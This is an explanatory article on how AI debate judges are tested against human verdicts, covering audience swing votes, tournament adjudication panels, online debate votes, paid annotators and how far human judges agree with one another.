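# Testing AI debate judges against human votes

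## What does it mean to test an AI debate judge against human votes?

An AI debate judge is a program, today usually a large language model, that takes in a debate and gives a winner, a ranking or a set of scores. Each debate is about a motion, which is a statement such as "Millennials don't stand a chance" that one side defends and the other opposes. No outside source can settle who won a debate, so researchers check these programs against people. They run the program on debates that an audience, a panel of tournament judges or a group of paid readers has already decided. The human result is the reference verdict, which many papers call "ground truth". The agreement rate is the share of debates in which the program and the people pick the same winner, so 36 matches in 50 debates is a rate of 72%.

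Most of the difficulty comes from the human votes. A live audience and a tournament panel answer different questions, so a program that agrees well with one may not agree with the other.

### Why anyone wants such a judge

Debating competitions struggle to find enough judges. In *Debate Judge Design based on LLM*, Nakae, Hachisu and colleagues cite this shortage as a reason to build an AI judge, noting that reliable judging takes high skill and long experience. The website debate.club already uses an AI adjudicator on some of its panels. According to its page *AI Adjudicators*, the AI either chairs the debate, in which case its result stands, or sits beside a human chair who keeps control of the ranking. *How the AI Evaluation Works*, also on debate.club, explains that a language model first reduces the transcript to a neutral record of what each speaker did. A statistical model with weights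 learned from real tournament results then ranks the teams, and the language model writes each debater about 500 words of coaching.

Schools have a similar interest. *Debate Guru* (Nadan, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor with about 50 students in grades 8 to 11 and reported gains in confidence and reasoning. For coaching, though, giving good advice matters more than picking the same winner as people do, and a count of matching verdicts does not measure the quality of the advice.

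Developers also use AI judges to score debating systems. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which writes all the speeches of an American policy debate, a school and college format heavy on quoted evidence. The team ran 20 simulated rounds against cases written by humans and gave the transcripts to a judge built on Google's Gemini, which awarded DeepDebater 17 of the 20 rounds (85%). Five debate coaches rated a few of the system's arguments above human ones, but no person judged the rounds. The team also gave the transcripts to Claude and GPT-4.1, which produced win rates of 80% and 83%, though the 83% is odd because 20 rounds allow only multiples of five. The three language models mostly agree with one another, and a test against human verdicts could show whether a human panel would agree with them.

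Human votes are expensive to collect. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the language model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, and five recruited raters judged each debate. Those 500 verdicts gave a win rate for only one model, 51.2%. Anyone who wants to compare thirty models, or to retest each new version, has to pay for more verdicts each time. An AI judge makes evaluation on that scale affordable, provided that its verdicts can stand in for human ones.

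The remaining use is in safety research. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that the exchange would bring out the truth even on questions the judge could not settle alone. The judge's decision then serves as a training signal. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues point out in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that debate is only as reliable as its adjudication, and that human judges vary a good deal. In some recent experiments, such as those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge is a language model weaker than the debaters. Systems trained on such a judge's verdicts would learn any systematic error it makes.

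### How the test runs

In *DebateBench*, for example, Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025) gathered YouTube recordings of tournament debates, discarded those with missing speeches or bad sound, and transcribed the rest with speech-recognition software. A small language model corrected the spelling and grammar, and people then checked every transcript and marked who was speaking. This left 256 speeches from 32 debates, along with the judging panel's official result for each debate.

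For each debate, the model received the motion, the transcript and a set of instructions adapted from the tournament's judging manual. The instructions were more than 18,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model then ranked the four teams, scored each speech from 50 to 100, and ranked the speeches. The researchers scored each team ranking by adding up the distances between the teams' predicted and actual places. A perfect ranking scores zero, and one that only swaps first and second place scores two.

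The three models tested, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were each off by about one place per team on average. A random ordering of the four teams would be off by 1.25 places on average, so the models did only a little better than chance. All three are now several generations old, so we can't infer from this result how a current model would do.

Other tests are much simpler. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) took written debates from debate.org, labelled the two debaters (A and B, for example), told the model to assume it was a debate evaluator, and asked it for only the winner's label.

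Before researchers could simply ask a language model who won a debate, they trained classifiers, programs that learn from decided debates which measurable features go with winning. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, counted how much each side used its own key words and took up its opponents', and predicted 65% of winners, compared with 50% by chance. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, used the style of the speeches and the strength of the topics each side raised. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, found that on debate.org, facts about the debaters and their voters, such as past wins and shared opinions, predicted winners with 68% accuracy, while features of the language gave 60%. Later classifiers built on BERT, an early language model that researchers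 fine-tuned for the task, reached about 80% on debates from the same site. Then Liu, Liu and He prompted general-purpose models and got 82% from GPT-3.5 and 86% from GPT-4, though on a somewhat different sample of debates. Long debates were still difficult to judge this way. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Debatrix*, had to feed them to ChatGPT speech by speech because a whole debate often exceeded its input limit.

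### Where the human verdicts come from

In an Oxford-style debate, two teams argue for and against a motion in front of a live audience. Zhang and colleagues used 108 such debates from Intelligence Squared, an American public debate series. Each speaker has seven minutes to open and two minutes to close, with about half an hour of questions and open argument in between. The audience votes for, against or undecided before the debate and again after it. Audience members need no training and don't have to explain their votes. The winner is the side with the larger swing, meaning the change in its share of the votes. On the motion about millennials, the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. Both could gain because undecided people made up their minds.

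In British Parliamentary debate, the format of the world university championships and of the 32 debates in *DebateBench*, four teams of two learn the motion fifteen minutes before they speak. Two teams support it (Opening and Closing Government) and two oppose it (Opening and Closing Opposition). Each team competes against all three others, including the one on its own side, so Opening Government can come first and Closing Government last. A reference verdict in this format therefore identifies the best team but may not show which side of the motion did better.

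Adjudicators decide the debates under written rules. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* gives the panel about fifteen minutes to agree on a ranking of the teams from first to fourth, with no ties. If the judges cannot agree, they vote on the places in dispute. The panel also scores each speaker from 50 to 100, and these scores must follow the majority's ranking rather than compromise with a dissenter. A researcher who downloads the results sees a single ranking, whether the panel was unanimous or divided three to two.

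In written online debates, the voters are readers rather than a live audience. On debate.org, two users post arguments in turn over several rounds, and other users vote. Durmus and Cardie collected 78,376 of these debates with 199,210 votes, or about two and a half votes per debate. Each voter awards three points for more convincing arguments, two for more reliable sources, one for better conduct and one for better spelling and grammar. A debater who wins on arguments can therefore still lose by four points to three if the opponent wins every other category. Another site, DebateArt, which supplied part of the test set for *Debatrix*, requires voters to explain their decisions and has moderators check them.

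Some studies pay raters to score single speeches instead of whole debates. A speech may be as long as a newspaper opinion piece, and the reference verdict is a score, often the average from several raters. The AI judge must give similar scores or rank the speeches in a similar order. Because no opponent has answered the speech, the raters cannot judge how well it would have held up against a rebuttal.

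### Three meanings of "winning"

Suppose a road bridge has collapsed and three engineers debate the cause before an audience of 100 people. Ann blames rusted bolts, Ben a design flaw, and Cleo an overloaded lorry. Before the debate, 20 people side with Ann, 40 with Ben and 25 with Cleo, and 15 are undecided. In her closing speech, Ann shocks the audience by revealing for the first time that an inspector had ignored three letters about the bolts. Afterwards, Ann has 45 votes, Ben 35 and Cleo 17, and 3 people are still undecided. Ann wins the audience vote because she gained 25 votes while both of her rivals lost some.

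An adjudicator at the back of the hall sets the letters aside because the rules forbid new arguments in a closing speech, when nobody can reply. Without the letters, Ann's case is only assertion. Ben explained every step of his theory and answered both rivals, while Cleo never dealt with his main objection, so Ben wins under the rules. A month later, a laboratory examines the metal and finds that the lorry was too heavy, as Cleo had argued.

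None of these verdicts is a mistake, because they answer different questions: who persuaded the audience, who debated best within the rules, and whose claim is true. The World Universities Debating Championships manual forbids final speakers from introducing new arguments, even though it acknowledges that doing so could often be very persuasive. Adjudicators have to judge as an imaginary "ordinary intelligent voter", who is well informed, has no prior views on the topic and is immune to sophistry. The manual concedes that perhaps no real person is like that. It also warns judges not to reward rabble-rousing on the grounds that the ordinary voter would have fallen for it. An adjudicator's verdict is therefore not a forecast of a real audience's vote, and a program that predicted real audiences perfectly could be a poor adjudicator.

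debate.club warns its users that the program's "evidence" score measures how well a speaker supports a case, not whether the case is correct. In safety research, the aim is to find the correct answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge marks each debater "correct" or "incorrect" and attaches a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00. Both debaters can be correct, or neither, so the debate need not have a winner. Under the jury prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the model has to both evaluate the quality of the arguments and determine which of two opposing statements is correct. For many motions, such as "Protest movements should recruit religious leaders", no laboratory test can show which side is correct.

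The three verdicts in the bridge debate could all differ only because there were three speakers. An ordinary two-sided debate has only two possible winners, so at least two of the three verdicts must agree, and often all three do. This makes it hard to interpret a match between the program and the audience. If both pick the side in favour, the program may have detected what persuaded the audience, or it may have applied a debating rulebook or its own opinion of the motion and reached the same result.

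The wording of the prompt can narrow down what the comparison means. Tiwari and colleagues gave their models the adjudicators' own manual and compared the output with adjudicators' rankings, so the models and the adjudicators at least had the same task. Liu, Liu and He asked which participant was the winner without defining "winner", while the readers of debate.org voted on a site whose score sheet includes spelling.

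## What does an audience vote measure?

The audience at an Oxford-style debate votes twice on the motion, not on who won. The organisers apply a rule to those two votes to determine the winner, and a different rule can produce a different winner from the same ballots.

### The swing rule

Under the swing rule, the side whose share of the audience grows more is the winner. Suppose 100 people vote as follows:

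| | Before | After | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 30% | 42% | +12 |
| Against | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Undecided | 30% | 8% | −22 |

The For side wins by 12 points to 10, although Against had more supporters at both votes and finished with half the audience. If the organisers had counted only the final vote, Against would have won. An AI judge that answered "Against" would be right only under this second rule, and it could not tell from the transcript which rule applied.

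If most of the audience arrives in favour of the motion, a final vote will probably favour it whatever the speakers do. Counting the change between votes taken before and after the debate separates the debate's effect from the audience's prior leaning, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues chose Oxford-style debates.

The swing in an audience's vote still depends partly on its starting opinions. A side that starts with 80% of the room can gain at most 20 points, while an opponent who starts with 10% can gain 90. The number of undecided people matters too. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) reports an experiment in which people gave their stance on questions such as whether the death penalty should be allowed, read a balanced summary, an emotional argument or a factual one, and then gave their stance again. People who began neutral changed their views more than people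 with entrenched opinions. The same speech could therefore produce a much larger swing in a hall full of undecided people than in one full of partisans.

The totals also don't show who moved. In the example, 12 undecided people may have gone to For and 10 to Against, with nobody changing sides. The percentages would be the same if all 22 had gone to Against while 12 of Against's original supporters crossed to For. For would then have won the debate by converting opponents, even though Against won over every undecided person who chose a side.

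### Predicting the Intelligence Squared results

Zhang and colleagues' 108 Intelligence Squared debates took place between September 2006 and September 2015, with two or three experts on each side. The For side won 52, the Against side won 53, and three ended in ties, so a constant baseline, which gives the same answer every time, would score about 50%. The researchers trained their classifier on all the debates but one, predicted the winner of the one left out, and repeated this for every debate. The classifier was 65% accurate when it first selected the most useful measures of how the sides handled each other's points, and 63% accurate when it used all of them. Classifiers based on how much each side spoke, or which words it used, did no better than chance.

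*Winning on the Merits* uses 118 debates, nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' set plus 11 more. The For side won 60, so the constant baseline is again close to 50%. Wang and colleagues assumed that some topics help one side however a speaker phrases them. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for the abolitionists. Their program inferred topic strength from the wording that tended to accompany winning arguments, without any labels marking topics as strong or weak, and could then do the same in a debate on an unfamiliar subject. It predicted the winner in 87 of the 118 debates (73.7%), compared with 78 (66.1%) for a standard classifier using the same linguistic features without topic strengths.

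That 73.7% is the best result from eight versions of the program, which differed in their starting guesses about topic strength and in whether a topic could be strong for both sides. The lowest-scoring version got 67.8%. The program's advantage over the standard classifier is therefore less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

Zhang and colleagues removed three ties, but Wang and colleagues mention removing only one from a set that includes those debates. At least two debates that Zhang's team treated as ties therefore seem to have a winner in Wang's data.

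Many of the other results were close. In 30% of Zhang and colleagues' debates, the two swings differed by less than 10 percentage points. In a hall of 400 people, a gap that size would disappear if 20 people switched their final votes from the winning side to the losing side. Some of the verdicts might therefore have gone the other way with a slightly different audience, but an agreement rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

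### The beliefs voters bring with them

On debate.org, many users list their politics, religion and opinions in their profiles, so researchers can compare voters with the debaters they preferred. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) studied political debates between a liberal and a conservative, and tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points to. Always choosing the same side of the motion was right 50.9% of the time, and a model based on the language of the debate was right 59.6% of the time. A model given only whether the voter's self-identified ideology matched each debater's was right 80.4% of the time, and adding language raised this to 81.8%.

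The language model in this comparison relied on counts of features such as questions, links, polite phrases and modal verbs, and could not follow an argument. The gap between 59.6% and 80.4% therefore makes the arguments seem to matter less than they did. But Durmus and Cardie also calculated a limit for any model that reads only the text. Such a model must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate. Because voters in the same debate disagreed, it could not have predicted more than 75.35% of these votes correctly.

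An AI judge that sees only a transcript has the same limit. The limit applies to individual votes, so the judge could still name the winner of every debate, but it would have to do so without knowing how many liberals and conservatives were in the audience.

Judging debates by changes of mind, as the swing rule does, rather than by points may reduce the effect of voters' ideology. The site decides winners on points, but its voters also state their position on the motion before and after reading, so Durmus and Cardie could also test which debater changed a voter's position. They used debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as an atheist and a Christian, and counted only voters who had changed their minds. Across all topics, shared religion and opinions predicted the successful debater 63.0% of the time, and the length of the text 61.0%. In the liberal–conservative debates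 across all topics, which were decided on points, shared opinions predicted the winner 74.0% of the time and length 56.9%. The two tests involved different beliefs and different voters, however, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

Ideology also has less influence on the overall result than on a single vote, since partisans on opposite sides partly cancel out. From their corpus, Durmus and Cardie selected 1,635 debates with at least five voters and a clear winner. The debaters' similarity to their audiences predicted 62.5% of winners, compared with 57.2% for a baseline that always made the same prediction. Debaters' previous win rates predicted 65.8%. That could be because good debaters keep winning, or because voters favour people they already know and admire.

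Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, tried to separate a side's general appeal from its appeal to one political camp. They borrowed a model from educational testing, where researchers estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In their version, the probability that voter *i* gives more points to side *j* is

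P = σ(α*ᵢ*φ*ⱼ* − β*ⱼ*)

Here α is the voter's position on a scale, such as liberal to conservative. The side's polarity, φ, is how strongly its appeal depends on that position, and β is how hard the side is to vote for, whatever the voter's position. The function σ converts the result into a probability.

Suppose some voters in an audience are at +1 on the scale and the rest are at −1. If a side has φ = 0 and β = −1, every voter has a 73% chance of preferring it. If it has φ = 1 and β = 0, the chance is also 73% for voters at +1, but 27% for voters at −1. The first side can expect to win whatever the mix of voters, while the second can expect to win only if most voters are at +1.

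Kornilova and colleagues fitted the model to 6,320 debates and 1,131 frequent voters from debate.org. The estimated positions separated liberals from conservatives, although the model did not use the voters' profiles. Removing β lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 60.4%, which suggests that general appeal also plays some part. Random guessing would score 50%, so even the full model leaves most of the voting unexplained.

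Prior beliefs may also change how much a debate helps people judge claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Compared with consultancy, debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics. The researchers attribute this gap partly to mainstream participants doing worse than sceptics under consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

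### Delivery and attendance

A live audience hears the speakers' voices and sees their faces, while an AI judge working from a transcript does not. The Intelligence Squared transcripts mark laughter and applause, which give some idea of how the audience responded to a speech. Zhang and colleagues found that both sides received similar reactions during the opening speeches, but that the eventual winners tended to get more laughter in the discussion and more applause at the end.

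These reactions predicted 60% of the winners in Zhang and colleagues' data, and 57% to 59% in Wang and colleagues', depending on the type of classifier. Removing them from Wang and colleagues' best model lowered its accuracy from 73.7% to 72.0%, a difference of two debates. Delivery could still matter more than this, because a calm, confident voice may win votes without making anyone clap, and a transcript wouldn't record it. It's also unclear whether good jokes win people over or people who already agree with a speaker laugh more readily.

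People choose to attend debates, so the audience is not a random sample of the public. Wang and colleagues note that Intelligence Squared audiences are more educated than those at most public debates. Some people may also come to support a particular speaker. A supporter can vote "undecided" before the debate and for the favoured side afterwards, which adds to that side's swing without any change of mind.

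### Does the winner change minds, or does naming a winner?

In Belluzzo and colleagues' debates between Llama 3.1 405B and experienced humans, the raters, unlike an Oxford-style audience, named a winner as well as giving their own opinion before and after. The six-turn debates were anonymised, so the raters could not judge by a speaker's name or reputation. They also scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

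The model won about half of the verdicts and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Its advantage was mostly in presentation, where it scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as they did on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. This suggests that raters noticed style even in an anonymous debate, and that human verdicts may partly reward it.

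The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the model or the human. The obvious explanation is that a debater changes a rater's mind, and the rater then gives that debater the win. If so, a verdict on who won is also a rough measure of who persuaded the rater.

Asking for a verdict could also create part of the swing, because someone who has just declared one side the winner may feel some pressure to agree with it and adjust their second answer to fit. Or the verdict and the swing could share a cause. A rater who already leans slightly towards one side may be kinder to its arguments, name it the winner and come away leaning further. The reported correlation fits all of these explanations.

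An experiment could help separate them. Researchers could ask one group of raters for their opinion before the verdict, a second group for the verdict first, and a third group only for their opinions. If opinions moved just as far in the third group, naming a winner could not be responsible for the shift. Intelligence Squared avoids this problem because its audience gives only opinions, and the organisers reveal the totals after the debate.

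### How one evening became a result about a machine

Project Debater, a system that IBM spent six years developing, had its first live public debates at an IBM office in San Francisco in June 2018. It argued aloud against Noa Ovadia about subsidies for space exploration and against Dan Zafrir about telemedicine. The Irish Times summed up the day as "man 1, machine 1". The audience thought the machine had worse delivery in both debates but conveyed more information. The machine also changed more minds than Zafrir did. The newspaper noted that many IBM employees were in the room and might have been rooting for it.

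IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* gives one audience result, from the debate with Ovadia. In a snap poll, most of the audience thought Project Debater had enriched their knowledge more than she had. IBM also said the system had responded convincingly enough "to persuade an audience to consider its position". But learning something from a speaker is different from being persuaded, and by the newspaper's score Project Debater won only one of the two debates.

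The same difference came up in February 2019, when Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world championships. According to Synced (2019), the winner would be the debater who moved more people to their side. TechSpot's *Human champion beats IBM's AI in debating challenge* reports that the audience consisted of journalists, technology workers and strong school debaters. The machine spoke in a mostly monotonous voice. Natarajan won. Carville and Kahn (2019), in *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*, wrote that IBM had come close but fallen short in its attempt "to prove machines can triumph over man".

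VentureBeat (2019) described the same vote as an apparent draw, because 17% of the people on each side had changed their minds. If the side in favour actually fell by 17 points while the side against rose by 17, that was a single shift in opinion and a clear win for Natarajan. Even if 17% of each side did switch, the vote wasn't necessarily a draw, because a larger side would have lost more people than a smaller one. When asked who had enriched their knowledge, more than half of the audience chose the machine and about 20% chose Natarajan. The machine therefore lost, drew or won depending on which question was used and how the vote was interpreted.

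In November 2019, the Cambridge Union debated whether AI would do more harm than good. Project Debater gave the opening speech for both sides, drawing on more than 1,000 arguments submitted by the public, and two humans then spoke on each team. The side defending AI won with 51.22% of the vote. Mitchell, in *Debating with Robots*, gives 51%, while Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, gives 52.1% and puts the audience at 300. If all 300 voted, 51.22% means roughly 154 votes to 146, so the debate would have been tied if four people had switched sides.

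By custom, audience members at the Union vote by leaving through one door or another at the end of a debate. The vote shows which side they favoured at the end, but not whether the debate changed anyone's mind. It also couldn't show how well the machine debated, because the machine argued for both sides. News outlets still used the vote to judge the machine's performance. KVIA's *IBM computer struggles in Cambridge debate on the dangers of AI* reported that the machine "didn’t quite match up to its human counterparts", while the headline of Global News' *IBM’s computer debater faces off against itself, comes out a winner* said it had won. Mitchell argues that the format encouraged the audience to see the machine as an aid to human thinking rather than treat the vote as a referendum on the technology.

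An audience vote on a debate covers the whole performance, including lines that people wrote in advance. At Cambridge, the IBM engineer Noam Slonim explained that the machine chose its jokes from a prepared bank rather than inventing them, so the audience was responding partly to work that wasn't the system's own.

IBM needed more debates to judge Project Debater itself, because a favorable motion or a friendly audience can sway the result of a single debate. Scientific American describes a later evaluation in which 15 members of a virtual audience assessed speeches by Project Debater and three expert humans on nearly 80 topics. Either factor has far less effect on a comparison of that size.

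### The case for audience votes

Audience votes have advantages as reference verdicts. They come from people who listened to a real debate, and the organisers already collect them, so a researcher can use a decade of Intelligence Squared results without recruiting or paying raters. An audience is also much larger than a judging panel, so one eccentric opinion has little effect on the total.

The votes also measure persuasion directly. Audience members only have to say what they think of the motion, without deciding what "winning" means or applying a rulebook they may have misunderstood. *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026) describes persuasion experiments with more than 100,000 participants. In such research, the outcome of interest is what people believe afterwards, so an expert's opinion of the speeches would be a poor substitute.

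Some evidence suggests that the votes also reflect the quality of the arguments. Wang and colleagues hired three people to read arguments from 20 Intelligence Squared debates, grouped by topic, without telling them who had won. Among the coherent topics, the readers rated an average of 44.4% as strong for the winning side and 30.1% for the losing side. All three found more strong topics on the winning side. Because they read text, the speakers' voices and the mood of the hall cannot explain the difference.

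To predict an audience vote, an AI judge needs the rule for deciding the winner. Researchers can give it the pre-debate percentages, explain the swing rule and ask which side will gain more. If it receives only the transcript and the question "who won?", it may reasonably pick the side that argued better and still be marked wrong because the other side had more undecided listeners to win over.

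## How far do trained adjudicators and paid raters agree with one another?

Trained judges often disagree about who won a debate. The National Debate Tournament, an American college championship, publishes each panel's votes. In 52 of its knockout debates from 2009 and 2015, two judges on the same panel picked the same winner only about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Outsiders usually can't calculate this figure for British Parliamentary tournaments, because panels there publish only a joint ranking.

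### How a panel reaches one ranking

A panel at the World Universities Debating Championships has a chair and several other judges, called wings, whose opinions count as much as the chair's. All of them must judge as the imaginary "ordinary intelligent voter". The championships' manual asks them to set aside specialist knowledge, to assess arguments without assuming any particular nationality or culture, and not to reward the speaking style of their home circuit or penalise an unfamiliar accent. If every judge managed this, it would hardly matter who sat on the panel. The manual was written for the 2015 championships because, without written norms, judges fell back on intuition and local habits.

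The judges discuss the debate before any vote, and the chair begins by asking each wing judge for a provisional ranking. Four teams can finish in 24 orders, so three judges can produce 13,824 combinations of rankings. Sometimes all the judges agree, or all but one. When the rankings have nothing in common, it is often because the judges understood a single argument differently, and the chair tries to find out which argument it was. Judges may change their minds, but they may not bargain over placements so that each gets part of what they wanted, because nobody could then justify the result. If they still disagree after about twelve minutes, they vote, and the chair breaks any tie.

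Suppose two of three judges initially rank Closing Opposition first, while the third prefers Opening Government. Whether the third judge is persuaded or outvoted, the published ranking has Closing Opposition first. An AI judge that picked Opening Government would be marked just as wrong as one that picked a team no judge had considered for first place.

Even the debaters may not learn that the judges disagreed. A chair who is outvoted asks a wing judge from the majority to explain the decision, at least for the teams in dispute. The speaker scores don't reveal the disagreement either, because a narrow gap between two teams means that the majority thought they were close, not that some judges preferred the other team.

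Discussion also makes the judges' final opinions depend on one another. If three judges agree after fifteen minutes of argument, one of them may have persuaded the other two. To measure how far they agree independently, a researcher would need the provisional rankings. Chairs already ask for these, so a tournament could record them with little extra work. Without them, nobody can tell whether the models in *DebateBench* made most of their mistakes on debates that had also divided the panel.

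### Where judges publish their votes

The National Debate Tournament uses American policy debate, the format for which Roush and colleagues built DeepDebater. Two teams compete, and each judge votes for one of them. Knockout panels usually have five judges. The National Debate Tournament's *Preliminary Round Records & Elimination Brackets* gives these votes for some years, including 2009 and 2015:

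| Panel's decision | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 6 | 9 |
| Split, but not by a single vote | 10 | 7 |
| Split by a single vote (3–2 or 4–3) | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 27 | 25 |

The judges split in 37 of the 52 debates (71%). In 20 of the 52 (38%), the other team would have won if one judge had voted differently.

The 64% agreement between judges is calculated from the same votes, as the average share of agreeing pairs over all 52 debates. A panel of five contains ten pairs of judges. In a 3–2 decision, only four of those pairs agree, three within the majority and one within the minority.

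On average, 78% of a panel's judges voted for the winner. This figure overstates how well one judge predicts a panel's decision, because each judge's own vote helped decide the result. An AI judge has no vote, so one that matched 78% of these results would do at least as well as a typical panel member. A 95% target would require far more agreement than the judges reach among themselves.

Judges probably agree more often over a whole tournament than in the knockout rounds, where teams are strong and often closely matched. Finals seem to be especially hard to call. In eleven finals with a recorded vote (eight between 1947 and 1956, plus 2009, 2013 and 2025), no panel was unanimous, and a single vote decided five of them. Yet the negative side, which opposes the motion, won all ten finals from 1947 to 1956, so a baseline that always answered "negative" would have picked every winner in that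 period.

Judges can split because the speakers leave an important question open. In 2013, Emporia State beat Northwestern 3–2 after the teams argued about what college debate should be for. Foley, a judge who voted for Emporia State, wrote in the tournament's *2013 Final Round Ballots* that both teams had attacked caricatures of each other's position and that neither had said enough about whether the two approaches could be combined. Foley thought the judges split largely because they had to work that out for themselves, and that another 30 to 45 seconds on the question from either team could have changed the vote substantially.

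Judges may also disagree about what they are supposed to be judging. In the 2025 final, Kansas proposed a carbon tax on private jets, superyachts and other luxuries. According to the tournament's *2025 NDT Alumni News*, Binghamton argued about Kansas's style of debate rather than the merits of the tax. It said that this style, based on evidence and policy analysis, exploited minorities and ignored the marginalisation of Black people in debate and society. Binghamton won 3–2. Judges might find it hard to vote for Binghamton, however well its team spoke, if they think a policy debate should be about the policy, or for Kansas if they think the activity itself is open to challenge.

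This disagreement is partly political and extends well beyond one final. The tournament's *NDT Book 2020* describes college debate in the 2010s as sometimes feeling like "two parallel activities", one concerned with traditional policy questions and the other with identity and political engagement. It also reports growing opposition to mutual preference judging, in which teams rate the judges in advance and organisers look for judges whom both teams rate highly. Critics think this system excludes some perspectives and protects policy teams from challenges to their approach. Because the system doesn't select panels at random from the available judges, a different way of choosing them could produce more agreement or less.

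### Do judges favour teams from home?

In *Rooting for the Home Team*, Falkenstien studied the early knockout rounds of the world championships in Manila and Berlin, where two of the four teams in each debate advanced. She divided teams and judges into North Americans, Europeans and Australasians, and checked whether teams did better with a judge from their own region.

Most of the judges were independent adjudicators, whom the organisers choose and subsidise for their experience. Universities bring the rest. Only Berlin published a list of its independent adjudicators. There, 21% of teams advanced when the panel had no independent adjudicator from their region, compared with 52% when it had one and 60% when it had two or more (N = 80, p = 0.05).

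The 21% is based on only 14 teams. Since half of all teams advance, the counts can be worked out from the percentages. Advancing teams made up 3 of the 14 with no independent adjudicator from their region, 16 of the 31 with one, and 21 of the 35 with two or more. If four more of those 14 teams had advanced, the 21% would have been 50%. The 80 results also come from only 20 debates, and a team that kept winning appears more than once. Falkenstien's significance test treats the results as independent, but only two teams can advance from each debate, so each team's result affects the others'. Since the p-value was already 0.05, this is suggestive evidence at best.

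The difference was larger when one team had at least two judges from its region and an opponent had none. Across both championships, the well-represented teams advanced 64% of the time and the unrepresented teams 20% (N = 50, p = 0.002). In Berlin, when the well-represented team had two independent adjudicators from its region, the figures were 72% and 16%. But in 26 match-ups between a team with two judges from its region and a team with one, each advanced half the time.

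Falkenstien takes this last result as evidence against deliberate cheating, because two loyal judges could outvote one. She thinks judges are more easily persuaded by arguments and styles they know, and then speak up for the teams that use them. The panel may stop discussing a team early if no judge speaks up for it. This explanation fits how panels work, since a judge who gives a generous account of a speech can change the others' minds. It could also explain why the judge's experience seemed to matter. When the opponent had two or more independent adjudicators from its region, a team advanced 20% of the time if it had no judge from its own region, 31% if it had a university's judge, and 50% if it had an independent adjudicator.

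Alternatively, some regions may produce better debaters, who later become judges. Teams from those regions would then win more often and also meet more judges from home, even if the judges were unbiased. Falkenstien doubts that talent is so unevenly spread among countries with good universities and well-funded debating programmes. She also points out that low-seeded teams, which were not expected to advance, did so 40% of the time with a judge from their region and 25% without one. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (p = 0.55). When only independent adjudicators were counted, the figures were 45% and zero (p = 0.09). Neither result is strong evidence against a difference in talent.

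Her better argument is that talent doesn't explain why a home judge matters most when the opponent has none. But none of the teams with a two-to-none advantage was North American, while 55% of the teams at that disadvantage were. If North American teams were weaker at these two championships, the results could look much the same. A fairer test would compare North American teams that had a home judge with those that didn't, but there were too few of them for a reliable answer. Assigning judges at random would be better still.

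Both championships took place before the manual existed, so its warnings about culture and accent may since have reduced any bias. If some bias remains, a researcher who uses tournament results as reference verdicts needs to know who sat on each panel. In Falkenstien's rounds, Europeans made up 48% of the judges but 40% of the teams. The transcript wouldn't show an AI judge that a team lost partly because nobody on the panel was used to its style, and a model trained on past results might even reproduce the bias.

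### Paid annotators: agreement on arguments but not on winners

Researchers who hire their own raters can collect each rater's opinion separately. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, did this for 51 written debates, of which 38 were between a person and a language model and 13 were between two models. The human debaters were amateurs who chose their own topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs or whether cannabis should be legal in the UK.

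Five professional annotators read the debates without knowing that some of the debaters were programs. They picked out the arguments and recorded whether each one had reasons behind it, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant, how convincing the argument was, and whether it dealt with counterarguments. They scored each argument from −2 to 2, then decided whether the first player had won, the second player had won, or the debate was a draw.

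The five annotators agreed closely on the quality of individual arguments but much less on who had won. Their average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement), was 0.86 for the arguments and 0.41 for the winner.

The scoring instructions may explain part of this gap, because they covered how to assess an argument but not how to combine the assessments into a verdict. One annotator might care most about a debater's best argument, and another about which objections went unanswered. In 27% of cases, the humans' chosen winner did not match the total of their argument scores.

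Some of the gap could also come from the method. De Wynter and Yuan revised the instructions after a trial round, which probably helped the annotators score arguments the same way. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, which makes sense on a scale from −2 to 2, but it is less clear what counts as a near miss when the answers are "first player", "second player" and "draw".

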